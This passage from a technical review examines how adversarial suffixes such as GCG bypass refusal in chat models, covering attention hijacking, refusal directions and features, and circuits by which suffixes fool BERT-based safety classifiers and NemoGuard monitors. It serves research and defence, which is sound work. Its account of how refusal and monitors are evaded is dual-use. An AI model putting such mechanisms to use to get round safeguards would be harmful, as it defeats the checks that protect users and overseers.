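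These findings can be reconciled in two ways. The search may find tokens that attract attention as sinks do but also have substantial value vectors. Alternatively, a sink could weaken refusal without contributing anything, by drawing attention away from the harmful words. Suppose a head spends half its attention on the harmful words in a request, and this adds 1 to the refusal direction. If a suffix token with a value of zero then takes 60% of the head's attention, the harmful words keep only 40% of their former weight and add 0.4 instead of 1, even though the suffix itself contributes nothing. Dominance doesn't measure this displacement. Suffixes may well work in both ways, in different heads.

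The difference matters for defences based on sinks. Removing sinks altogether would risk the gibberish that followed when software deleted the first tokens. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* suggests that more selective changes may be possible. When a user asks a model to repeat one word many times, it can drift into unrelated text. The study traced this to the circuit that creates the sink at the first token, which long repetitions disrupt, and fixed it with a targeted patch that didn't harm the model's overall performance. But a patch for one model may not suit another, because different models may create sinks through different circuits. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) identified the components that produce sinks in that model, then found that for each component, architectures that lack it still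 develop sinks.

### Attention slipping away from the request

If a suffix takes up more of the attention, less remains for the request. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured this loss. For each head in each layer, they added up the weights that the last token of the prompt gives to the harmful request. They then divided this sum by what it had been when the request stood alone:

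$$\mathrm{AR} = \frac{p_{\text{attack}}}{p_{\text{alone}}}$$

A head that gave the request 40% of its attention before the attack and 12% during it has an attention rate of 0.3.

The team ran GCG on 100 harmful requests in each of four models with seven to nine billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, the median attention rate fell from about 0.8 at the start of the search, when the suffix was in place but not yet optimized, to about 0.3 at the end. Adding any text diverts some attention, which accounts for the earlier drop from 1 to 0.8. The suffix stayed the same length during the search, so the rest of the drop came from the choice of tokens. Attention rates also fell in Mistral, Qwen and Llama.

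Hu and colleagues argue that slipping occurs in jailbreaks generally. They examined AutoDAN, which evolves a readable text around the request, and many-shot jailbreaking, which puts a long series of example conversations in front of it. These attacks don't improve token by token as a GCG suffix does, so the team took finished attacks and replaced 12.5%, 25%, 50% or all of the added text with the letter "x". The more of the original text remained, the more often the attack succeeded and the less attention the request received. But a row of x's is a weak comparison, because almost any real text might draw more attention. Harmless prose of the same length would have shown whether the attack text diverts an unusual amount of attention.

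The team also found that two existing defences, SmoothLLM and Token Highlighter, restored attention to the request, and restored more of it at stronger settings. Both change the prompt's tokens or their embeddings. GCG suffixes are fragile, so such changes would often break the attack directly, and attention would return to the request as a result. The correlation is what slipping predicts, but it doesn't show that the lost attention caused the harmful answer.

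### Sharpening attention as a test

To change attention directly, Hu and colleagues divided the scores for the prompt's tokens by a temperature $T$ below 1 before the softmax. This makes large attention weights larger and small ones smaller, but keeps the prompt's total weight the same. With $T = 0.5$, the new weights are proportional to the squares of the old ones, so weights of 60%, 30% and 10% become about 78%, 20% and 2%.

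The test used attack prompts that had already succeeded, made with GCG, AutoDAN, many-shot jailbreaking and PAIR. Answer quality is each model's win rate against an older OpenAI model, as judged by GPT-4.

| Model | Attack success with sharpening | Answer quality without it | Answer quality with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 75% | 79.5% | 78.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53% | 79.1% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 86.8% | 84.4% |
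| Gemma 2 9B | 28% | 87.1% | 84.4% |

On average, sharpening roughly halved attack success and lowered quality by about 2.4 points. Token Highlighter did slightly better, reducing attack success to 48% with hardly any loss of quality, but it needs a gradient computation for each prompt, while sharpening takes no extra time or memory. SmoothLLM reduced attack success to 29% but lowered quality by 17 points. All the prompts had worked before the defence, so success started at 100% and could only fall. Hu and colleagues also ran GCG against models with sharpening switched on, and report that sharpening still helped, particularly in models that are otherwise easy to attack.

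Sharpening is hard to interpret as a test of whether slipping causes jailbreaks. In the example with weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, suppose the first token belongs to the suffix and the second to the request. Sharpening then reduces the request's weight from 30% to 20%, which makes the slipping worse. Hu and colleagues expect that in such cases the model will lose track of what the user wanted and fail to write a relevant harmful answer, which also counts as a successful defence. The method can therefore work either by restoring attention to the request or by removing even more of it, and the success rates don't show which happened.

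The suffix can't work only by drawing attention away from the request, because a model that ignored the request couldn't answer it. The attention rate covers only the last token of the prompt, where the model determines how the reply will begin. Later tokens have their own queries and can attend to the request for details. *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) looked for the components that make an attacked model begin with "Sure", and found that the most important ones attended to the system prompt, the request and the suffix at the same time. Without these components, the model tended to begin with a refusal.

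### When the optimized tokens come first

Hijacking and slipping both describe what happens when the optimized text is close to the answer. GCG can also optimize tokens that go before the request. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) compared the two placements on 100 harmful requests and five models. Prefixes succeeded more often than suffixes on Qwen2.5 7B (60% against 45%) and less often on Mistral 7B (71% against 94%). On the other three models, the difference was eight percentage points or less.

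Successful suffixes drew heavy attention in the later layers, as the hijacking account predicts. With successful prefixes, most layers attended mainly to the harmful request, and only the early layers gave much attention to the prefix. Many of these prefix attacks might show little slipping by Hu and colleagues' measure, even though the models complied.

The order of the text suggests why. A prefix can change the vectors at the request's positions because the request's tokens attend to it, while a suffix comes too late to change them. In the later layers, the template tokens could then attend to the request, as they would in a normal prompt, and receive information that the prefix altered in the early layers. A dominance score would attribute the prefix's contribution to the request, for the same reason that it can attribute information from the request to a suffix.

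Eddoubi and colleagues measured attention from the words of the target answer rather than from the template tokens, and used weights rather than contributions, so their result doesn't contradict the knockout tests on suffixes. It means that high attention to optimized tokens just before the answer is one way to bypass refusal, and that a monitor that checks only for this pattern could miss a prefix.

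Some strings also work in a position they weren't optimized for. The team tested suffixes made for Llama 2 7B on Vicuna 7B. The attack succeeded on 24% of requests with the string in its original position, and on 73% when success in either position counted. For at least 49% of requests, then, it worked only when the string came first. This may be easier in Vicuna, because its safeguards are weak and many kinds of disturbance can push it into answering. Trying the second position added much less in better-defended models. Even so, the strings that worked when placed first did not need to be next to the template tokens.

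### Content or displacement

For suffixes, the accounts agree that the template tokens receive a lot from the suffix and less from the request, and that the model becomes less likely to refuse. The hijacking account attributes the drop in refusals to what the suffix adds to the template tokens, while the slipping account attributes it to what they no longer receive from the request. The two changes usually occur together, so measuring either will tend to predict whether an attack succeeds.

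A suffix could work by drawing attention away from the request or by contributing content of its own. An experiment could separate these explanations by setting the suffix's value vectors to zero at the template tokens during a successful attack, while leaving the attention weights unchanged. The request would get as little attention as before, but the suffix would contribute nothing. If the attack still worked, displacing attention would be enough. If it failed, the attack would need the suffix's content. Ordinary knockout doesn't separate the two because it removes the content and restores attention to the request at the same time.

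Yin and colleagues provide some evidence that content matters. They split each head's contribution to the refusal direction according to the tokens it came from:

$$z_k = a_k \cdot \frac{v_k \cdot r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $a_k$ is the attention from the end of the prompt to token $k$, $v_k$ is the token's value vector, and $r$ is the refusal direction as that head can express it. The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ come from harmless prompts. The formula combines the two earlier approaches by tracking both where a contribution came from and whether it promotes refusal.

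In the early heads that attacks suppress, the attack's tokens had a median contribution of about −1.5, while the request's tokens contributed close to zero. If the attack only displaced the request, its tokens would also contribute close to zero, roughly as harmless text does. Suppressing these heads is enough to bypass most refusals, and the choice of heads matters. When Yin and colleagues suppressed about 20 random heads as a control, Llama 3 8B answered only 4.0% of the requests it had refused, and Llama 2 7B only 10.2%.

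The token contributions come from a mix of GCG and readable attacks such as PAIR and AutoDAN, so they may not describe optimized suffixes alone. They are also based on rare successes. From about 10,000 attack samples, the team kept only those in which the model refused the plain request but answered the attack version, which left 176 pairs for Llama 3 and 378 for Llama 2.

The same tokens had the opposite effect on another group of heads, in the middle layers, where they contributed about +1.5 and strengthened the refusal signal, so the suffix doesn't simply push the whole model away from refusal. This doesn't fit neatly with sinks that weaken the signal layer after layer, although cancellation between heads could still lower the total, and the studies covered different sets of attacks.

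## Whether refusal depends on one mechanism or several

Arditi and colleagues stopped chat models from refusing most harmful requests by removing one direction from their activations. This shows that refusal depends on that direction, but not that refusal has only one mechanism. Several signals might add up along the direction, or the direction might be one step in a longer process. Removing it would stop refusals in either case.

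### Cones of refusal directions

Subtracting one average from another gives a single direction for each layer and position. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to look for more. They started from a random vector and adjusted it until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and removing it made the model answer harmful ones. Another term in the loss penalized changes to the model's answers to harmless requests when the vector was removed. In Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, these directions controlled refusal about as well as Arditi's or better. They also had fewer side effects, with a 40% smaller average loss of accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness.

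Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole regions of such directions. Given perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ of length one, the region is

$$R_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

A concept cone is a region of directions formed by combining vectors with non-negative coefficients, where every direction in the region controls refusal. With two perpendicular vectors, the region is the quarter of a plane between them. The coefficients can't be negative because reversing a vector would make it weaken refusal instead of strengthening it.

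To test each cone, the team drew 256 directions from it and measured how many harmful requests the model answered with each one removed. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model, though the weakest directions were much less effective in cones with more dimensions. Larger Qwen2.5 models supported cones of higher dimension, perhaps because their residual streams can hold more perpendicular directions.

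If refusal involved only one direction, removing a perpendicular one should not affect refusal, so the cones are evidence that other directions matter. But perpendicular directions can belong to the same mechanism, because a later layer may compute one from the other. Wollschläger and colleagues found such a case. Removing a refusal direction perpendicular to the usual one weakened the usual one in later layers, and removing the usual one also weakened the perpendicular one.

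They therefore defined a stricter test. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are representationally independent if, in every layer $\ell$,

$$\cos(x^{(\ell)}, \lambda) = \cos(x^{(\ell)}_{-\mu}, \lambda) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(x^{(\ell)}, \mu) = \cos(x^{(\ell)}_{-\lambda}, \mu)$$

where $x^{(\ell)}_{-\mu}$ is the activation in a run with $\mu$ removed. In words, removing either direction leaves the other as strong as before. By penalizing violations of this rule, the search found several directions that were nearly independent of the usual one and of each other. Removing any of them worked better than removing a random direction, although success declined as the search added more. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four together worked better than removing the usual direction. Combining ordinary refusal directions from different layers gave no such improvement.

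These results suggest that refusal draws on several signals, but not that each signal can produce a refusal alone. If each could, the model would still refuse after one was removed. Suppose instead that the model makes a single decision by adding up three independent signals, with strengths of 3, 2 and 2, and refuses when the total is at least 6. Removing any one signal then stops the refusal.

A search for directions could also find ones that the model never uses in response to real text. To check this, Wollschläger and colleagues used GCG with an added reward for suppressing one of the independent directions. The suffixes greatly weakened that direction and succeeded 36% of the time, so text can at least affect it. But the suffixes were also optimised to produce an agreeable opening, so they may have succeeded for a reason other than weakening the direction. Every search for directions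 also used the same target answers, which the team had produced with the usual refusal direction, and this may have favoured directions related to it.

### Recognizing harm without refusing

Harmfulness and refusal are hard to separate because they usually occur together. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They compared activations at the last token of the request and at the last template token before the answer.

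When the model answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request were closer to those for other harmful requests. At the last of the template tokens that follow the request, they were closer to those for harmless requests that the model answered. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. The activations therefore seem to reflect harmfulness at the end of the request and the decision to refuse at the last template token. Consistent with this, models refused far fewer harmful requests when the researchers left out the template tokens.

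Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from activations at the end of the request. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity to the refusal direction was only about 0.1. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates couldn't show whether the two had different roles. The team therefore asked the model after each request whether the request could cause harm, and required it to answer "Certainly" or "No".

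| Request | Normal answer | Change to the activations | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Add harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Make a cake | No | Add refusal direction | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | Subtract harmfulness direction | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | Add refusal direction | No |

The harmfulness direction changed the answer as one would expect if it represents harm. The refusal direction gave "No" even for the bomb, where "No" means that the request is harmless. It seems to make words that resemble a refusal more likely, whatever they mean in context. This weakens the cake result, because a push towards "No" would hide any change in the model's judgement. Neutral labels such as "A" and "B" would avoid the problem. A reader of the researchers' online summary objected that answering "No" differs from declining to answer. One of the researchers replied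 that "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, and that it may act shallowly by producing refusal words.

Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks greatly reduced the refusal signal while the model still represented the prompt as harmful. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests also had little effect on the harmfulness signal. In a suffix attack, part of the separation between the two signals follows from the order of the text, since the suffix comes after the request and can't change the vector at the request's last token.

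*HARC* found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B were most similar around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular in the late layers. The attacks it tested, which did not include GCG, also had different effects. Asking the model to play an unrestricted character suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal active, while hiding a request in computer code suppressed both. After the role-play attack, both signals were strong again while the model wrote its harmful answer, but this was too late to stop it.

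Different attacks may exploit different features of a prompt. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* trained probes on 10,800 attempts from 35 attack methods. The probes distinguished successful attempts from failures but did much worse on methods left out of their training. Probes can fail for other reasons, but if all the attacks worked in the same way, the probes should have done better on those methods.

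### Harm features and refusal features

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to test whether recognizing harm leads to refusal. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In each layer, they selected the ten features closest to the refusal direction. Across all layers, they then kept the 20 of these with the largest estimated effect on the first word of the reply.

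The team did this for seven categories of harmful request. It labeled the features that appeared for every category "refusal features" (seven in Gemma and ten in Llama) and the rest "harm features". This rule can mislabel a feature, because one that represents danger in general would appear in every category and count as a refusal feature.

Suppressing the harm features reduced the refusal features' activation at the template tokens by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing a random set of features 100 times as large reduced it by 5% and 19%, so harm features seem to help activate refusal features. In Llama, however, suppressing only the harm features for a category rarely stopped the refusal, so the refusal features may not need to be fully active for Llama to refuse.

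To study attacks, Yeo and colleagues took harmful requests disguised as harmless ones and used GPT-4o to make the harm obvious again. They compared the features' activations on the two versions.

| Model | Attack outcome | Drop in refusal features | Drop in harm features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Success | 73% | 49% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Failure | 18% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Success | 40% | 10% |
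| Llama 3.1 8B | Failure | 10% | 5% |

In both models, successful attacks reduced the refusal features about four times as much as failed attacks did. The harm features hardly changed in Llama, which fits the results of Zhao and colleagues, but they fell by half in Gemma.

Yeo and colleagues found GCG ineffective on both models. Ben-Tov and colleagues found working GCG suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, so the failure may be due more to how the search was run than to the model's resistance. Yeo's team instead tested readable suffixes that presented the request as fiction or satire, which reduced the refusal features by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. In one Gemma example, most of the effect came with a single word about fiction, after which suppressing the harm features added little. But a suffix about fiction has an ordinary meaning that could change how the model interprets a request, so this experiment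 is weak evidence about unreadable suffixes.

Refusal may also have backup mechanisms. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, searched the same two models for sets of features whose removal led to harmful answers. They found such sets for 70% of 861 harmful prompts in Llama and 33% in Gemma. Removing the same number of randomly chosen active features never produced a harmful answer in Llama and did so only five times in Gemma.

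Many of the features in these sets were inactive on the prompts. Yet when the researchers removed only the active features, the number of successes fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. Removing the active features must have switched on some of the inactive ones, which then helped preserve the refusal.

In Llama, though, most of the features that switched on did so at the start-of-text token. This token can't attend to anything after it, so its vector contains no information about the request, and features that become active there can't be a backup for detecting harm. The removal may instead have disturbed the attention sink that usually forms at the first token. The evidence for a backup is better in Gemma, where strengthening these features at the first token made the model call meditation harmful and, at higher strengths, refuse to discuss it.

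### Many reasons to refuse

Models also decline requests that are incomplete or beyond their abilities. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 types of refusal. Pairs of directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were almost perpendicular.

Adding any of the 11 directions nevertheless made models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The directions differed mainly in how they made models refuse. A direction from incomplete requests led to short expressions of confusion, while directions from safety refusals led to replies about harm or the law. Sparse autoencoders revealed a small core of features common to all 11 types of refusal and many others specific to a few. Removing a single direction computed from a mixture of all the types reversed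 70% to 87% of refusals in three models.

These findings fit a process in which different reasons for refusing feed into a smaller set of shared features. But steering alone cannot establish this, because strong steering may produce refusals without going through the usual process. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* reports that adding a harm direction during an attack on Qwen2.5 1.5B restored at best 71% to 83% of refusals, and also made the model refuse 40% to 50% of harmless requests. Joad and colleagues also report two removal results that are hard to reconcile. Removing the main safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but it reversed only 2% to 14% of refusals in their mixed test set.

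### A circuit in safety classifiers

Some developers screen prompts with a separate classifier that labels each one safe or unsafe. GCG can fool these classifiers too. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* (ICML 2026) traced such attacks through four classifiers from the BERT family of language models, which read text but don't generate it.

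The study used activation patching and a faster gradient-based approximation, and found the same two stages in all four classifiers. First, an adversarial signal forms in the early MLPs at the suffix positions. Attention then carries it to the rest of the text. This second stage depends on the keys at the suffix positions, which affect how much other tokens attend to the suffix.

Separate GCG searches produced suffixes that activated the same small set of MLP neurons. Interpreting these neurons let researchers write readable prompts that had the same effect. These prompts also fooled NemoGuard safety monitors about ten times as large. This success is good evidence for the interpretation, because the interpretation correctly predicted new attacks as well as explaining old ones.

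The findings on BERT classifiers may not apply to chat models. BERT models process text in both directions, so a suffix can change the vectors of the request before it, which can't happen in a chat model. Fooling a classifier also requires changing only one label, whereas an attack on a chat model has to get past the refusal and still obtain a relevant answer. A superficial cue may be enough to change a label. *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2025) found that safeguard models often rely on keywords that happened to go with certain labels in training.

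The training data can affect how concentrated a mechanism is, even in classifiers. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) switched off attention heads one at a time in classifiers that detect toxic text. With one dataset, a single head mattered far more than the rest, but with another the effect was spread over many heads.

The second stage of the classifier circuit resembles attention hijacking in chat models. Evidence about the first stage is less direct. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) attributes refusal mainly to MLP outputs, and the most important ones in Llama 3.1 8B are concentrated in the first few layers and the last layer. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) finds that MLPs push towards refusal about equally for harmful and harmless requests, while attention distinguishes between the two. Both could be right if refusal needs a constant push from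 MLPs and attention determines whether that push is enough. Neither result concerns MLPs at the positions of an adversarial suffix.

One could test the first stage by running a chat model on a successful attack and replacing the early MLP outputs at the suffix positions with those from a failed suffix of the same length. The successful suffix's embeddings would stay in place. If the model then refused, and similar replacements elsewhere did not cause refusal, the attack would depend on a signal from these MLPs, as attacks on the classifiers do.

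### What would count as a specific circuit

*Accelerating Adversarial Suffix Optimization via Continuous Relaxation and Activation-Guided Objectives* (Çakar and colleagues, 2026) concluded that refusal is localized, because suppressing it at one layer and position worked best. A later version of the study, also from 2026, concluded instead that refusal is distributed, because suppressing it everywhere worked best. A claim about where refusal happens needs a test that doesn't depend on how well an attack search performs.

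A circuit is a set of components, or connections between them, that carries out a particular behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures sufficiency by keeping only the circuit's connections intact and checking whether the model still gives the right output. It measures necessity by disabling those connections and leaving the rest intact. For refusal, the right output would be to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. A specific circuit should also be small, since the whole model would pass the sufficiency test.

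*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) compares proposed circuits with random ones to check whether a circuit matters more to a behaviour than other connections do. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests, and someone proposes that a circuit with 2% of its connections produces the refusals. It would seem strong evidence if the circuit alone refused 90% and the model without it refused 10%, unless removing a random 2% of connections also lowered the rate to 10%. Another test is needed to find backups, which are parts that become active only when others fail. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) calls this test completeness, and a circuit passes if it includes everything the model uses for the behaviour, including backups.

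Finding the refusal direction or the independent directions doesn't establish a circuit, because it doesn't show which components produce or respond to them. Yeo and colleagues tested a link from harm features to refusal features against a random control, but did not identify the attention heads and MLPs that form this link. Yin and colleagues came closer to identifying a circuit. They found strong evidence that eight early attention heads are necessary for most refusals, but this doesn't show that the heads are sufficient.

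*How Alignment Routes* (2026) tests the connections between components more directly. It swaps activations between runs to find components that may trigger a refusal or another policy response, then disables them to see whether the contributions of later attention heads change. It claims to have located one part of the route from recognizing content to responding, not the origin of refusal in general.

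The work on suffixes has better evidence about routes. Ben-Tov and colleagues used knockout and patching to trace most of their attacks to the connection between the suffix and the template, but they tested whole groups of positions, so their results don't single out a small set of components. The BERT study comes closest to identifying a specific circuit. It found particular neurons and a route through attention, and its predictions were successful, but it explains how attacks fool classifiers, not how chat models refuse.

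A circuit that passes every test in one model may not exist in another. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 150 one-billion-parameter models with the same safety training. When two models came from the same pretraining run, their rates of answering each jailbreak prompt had a correlation of 0.984. When they came from separate runs on the same data, the correlation was 0.811, barely higher than the 0.779 for models pretrained on different data. The prompts were not GCG attacks, and two models can share a circuit even if it responds to different prompts in each. Still, a general claim about refusal in chat models should hold across several separately pretrained models.

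## Why models respond to such prompts at all

The mechanisms traced so far explain how particular strings act on a model, but not why such strings exist. One reason is the sheer number of possible strings. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $(10^5)^{20} = 10^{100}$ strings of 20 tokens, and a training text of $10^{14}$ tokens contains at most $10^{14}$ of these strings. If only one string in $10^{50}$ got past a model's refusal, $10^{50}$ strings would still do so.

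The large number of possible prompts doesn't guarantee that one will produce a given reply, though, because there are also $10^{100}$ possible 20-token replies, an average of one prompt for each. Cherepanova and Zou hardly ever found a prompt that produced a random string. Something about the model must make some outputs much easier to reach than others, and researchers have proposed four explanations. Much of the evidence comes from image classifiers, where an adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change the classifier's label.

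### Patterns that predict well but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that classifiers learn real patterns that people can't see. Let $y$ be the correct label, either $+1$ or $-1$, and let $f(x)$ measure some feature of an image $x$. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst permitted change $\delta$ to the image:

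$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

A fragile feature helps a classifier predict the correct label, but small changes to the input can make it misleading. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, so classifiers come to rely on fragile ones. An attacker can change those features without changing what a person sees.

If this is right, an adversarial change should carry real information about the class it imitates. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image until a classifier gave it a chosen wrong label, then stored it under that label. A picture of a dog might now be labelled as a cat, so to a person the whole dataset looked mislabelled. They then trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on unaltered ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the new classifier was right 63.3%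 of the time when the wrong labels had been chosen at random, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training.

Some visible information may have contributed to that result. A stricter version gave each class one fixed wrong label, so the visible content pointed consistently to the wrong answer. The new classifier still scored 43.7%. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful these patterns are, arguing that if they were as useful as natural features, a model should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

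In language, the closest equivalent is a word that happens to go with a label. Wallace and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word $w$ and a label $c$ occur together with how often they would by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w, c) = \log\frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

The strongest trigger for "contradiction" was the word with the highest score for that label. Other high-scoring words worked without a gradient search, and three of them each cut one model's accuracy on the "follows" pairs from 89% to below 4%. *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* (2022) tried the same approach on a classifier that looks for unfair terms in contracts. Words taken from the training data worked without any access to the model, though less well than optimized triggers.

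Word counts explained much less in reading comprehension, where a model answers a question by picking out part of a passage. Inserting high-scoring words worked only slightly better than inserting the target answer alone. The models seemed to use another shortcut, which word frequencies would not reveal. They chose an answer because it was of the right type, such as a place for a "where" question. When Wallace and colleagues cut each question down to its question word, the triggers succeeded 96% to 100% of the time.

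A test this direct is still needed for chat models, such as building a working suffix from the statistics of a model's training data instead of searching for one. *FlipJev* (2026) examines the related question of whether suffixes that flip a decision model's answers work as commands or through particular words, regardless of what those words request.

### Features that share dimensions

The second explanation concerns how a model stores its features. Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 tokens using vectors with 4,096 dimensions, so the directions for different tokens can't all be perpendicular. The packing of features into overlapping directions, which sparse autoencoders try to undo, is called superposition. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length one, reading feature $j$ from the activation $h$ gives

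$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\, v_j^\top v_i$$

A model's reading of one feature includes interference from other features that overlap with it. This interference is usually small because few features are active at once, but an attacker can choose inputs that make many small contributions add up. Suppose a feature has an overlap of 0.05 with each of 200 others. Activating one of them at strength 0.1 adds only 0.005 to the reading, but activating all 200 at that strength adds 1, so the feature looks strongly present although nothing in the input expresses it. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that this is why adversarial changes look like noise. The features an attacker uses don't need to have anything in common except their overlap with the target.

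*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that vulnerability to adversarial inputs more than tripled as superposition formed in small networks trained to compress a list of features and rebuild it. Vulnerability also closely followed the number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis found that training such networks on adversarial inputs in turn reduced the number of features they represented.

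Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted what an attack should look like. In a linear network with input matrix $W_e$ and a readout direction $w_c$ for each class $c$, the most efficient small change from class $j$ to class $k$ is

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

Attacks found by gradient search matched this formula with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the formula also holds for linear networks without superposition, so it doesn't show on its own that superposition causes the weakness. A control experiment gives better evidence that it does. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it made the class directions perpendicular, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

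Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output. When the layer had two dimensions for ten classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89. When it had ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but may not be necessary.

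Nobody can measure superposition directly in larger networks, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders on ResNet18, an image classifier. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust versions more accurately, which suggests less superposition. Attacked images also activated an average of 351 features in the last stage, compared with 126 for clean images. But according to the survey, Bereska and colleagues (2025) counted features differently and found that the number can rise as a network becomes more robust.

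None of these experiments attacked a language model. The explanation would apply to a suffix if the features of its tokens each overlapped slightly with the refusal direction and together cancelled it. Ball and colleagues found that a suffix's push against that direction was the best overall predictor of its success. This finding is compatible with the explanation, but other mechanisms would also produce such a push.

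### Inputs that training never constrained

The third explanation is that the search moves away from familiar text until it reaches a string that happens to give the desired output. Training shapes a model's behaviour on inputs like those it has seen. On other inputs, the output depends on whatever the weights happen to compute, and glitch tokens are the simplest case. If this explanation is right, the string works because of an accident in one set of weights, and it should fail on a second model trained in the same way from a different random start.

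Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, looked for such accidents in image classifiers. For each classifier they attacked, they trained four more that differed only in their random start. They measured how far the attack moved the average prediction of those four, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means as much change as swapping in a real image of the target class. Of the successful attacks, 64% scored below 0.1 at the weakest setting, but only 0.2% did when the attacks were eight times as strong. In the stronger attacks, gradient search almost always exploited something that the other classifiers had learned too.

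The accidental successes were also fragile. Crawford and colleagues made a set of attacks designed not to transfer, then applied small rotations, crops and colour changes to the images. About 86% of the images were then classified correctly again, compared with 4.5% for ordinary attacks.

Optimized prompts are fragile. Changing a single token usually broke the prompts that Cherepanova and Zou found. Prompts that work on many different requests can also be rare. Arditi and colleagues optimized 100 suffixes for Qwen 1.8B, each on one request, and selected one that worked on a wide range of requests. They had difficulty finding suffixes that also transferred between models.

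But unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, because random suffixes are just as unfamiliar and left Qwen's refusal signal high. The lack of training makes strange behaviour possible but doesn't explain why a particular string produces compliance. The image results are also an imperfect guide, because adversarial images are very close to real ones, whereas an optimized prompt is far from any normal sentence.

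### Behaviours that a model retains

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a theorem that needs no details of the network. They treat the model as a probability distribution over text and split it into a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. Each sentence also has a behaviour score from $-1$ to $+1$. The theorem has three assumptions:

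- The weight $\alpha$ is greater than zero.
- The bad component's average score stays at or below some negative number $\gamma$ after every possible prompt.
- The components remain distinguishable. In text sampled from $P_-$, each new sentence favours $P_-$ over $P_+$ by more than $\beta$ on average, measured as a log-probability ratio.

Under these assumptions, for any small $\epsilon$ there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$. A prompt of this many sentences is enough:

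$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

The proof works like using evidence to update odds. A prompt $s$ multiplies the odds of the bad component by $P_-(s)/P_+(s)$, and a typical sentence from $P_-$ multiplies them by at least $e^\beta$. If $\alpha$ is one in a million, $\beta$ is 3 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the formula gives 5.8, so six sentences are enough. If further training made the bad component a million times rarer, 11 sentences would be enough.

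Sampling $n$ replies and keeping the best-behaved one lengthens the prompt an attacker needs by only $(\log n)/\beta$ sentences, which is 2.3 sentences for 1,000 replies in this example. In a conversation, the attacker also has to write more because the model's own well-behaved replies count as evidence for $P_+$.

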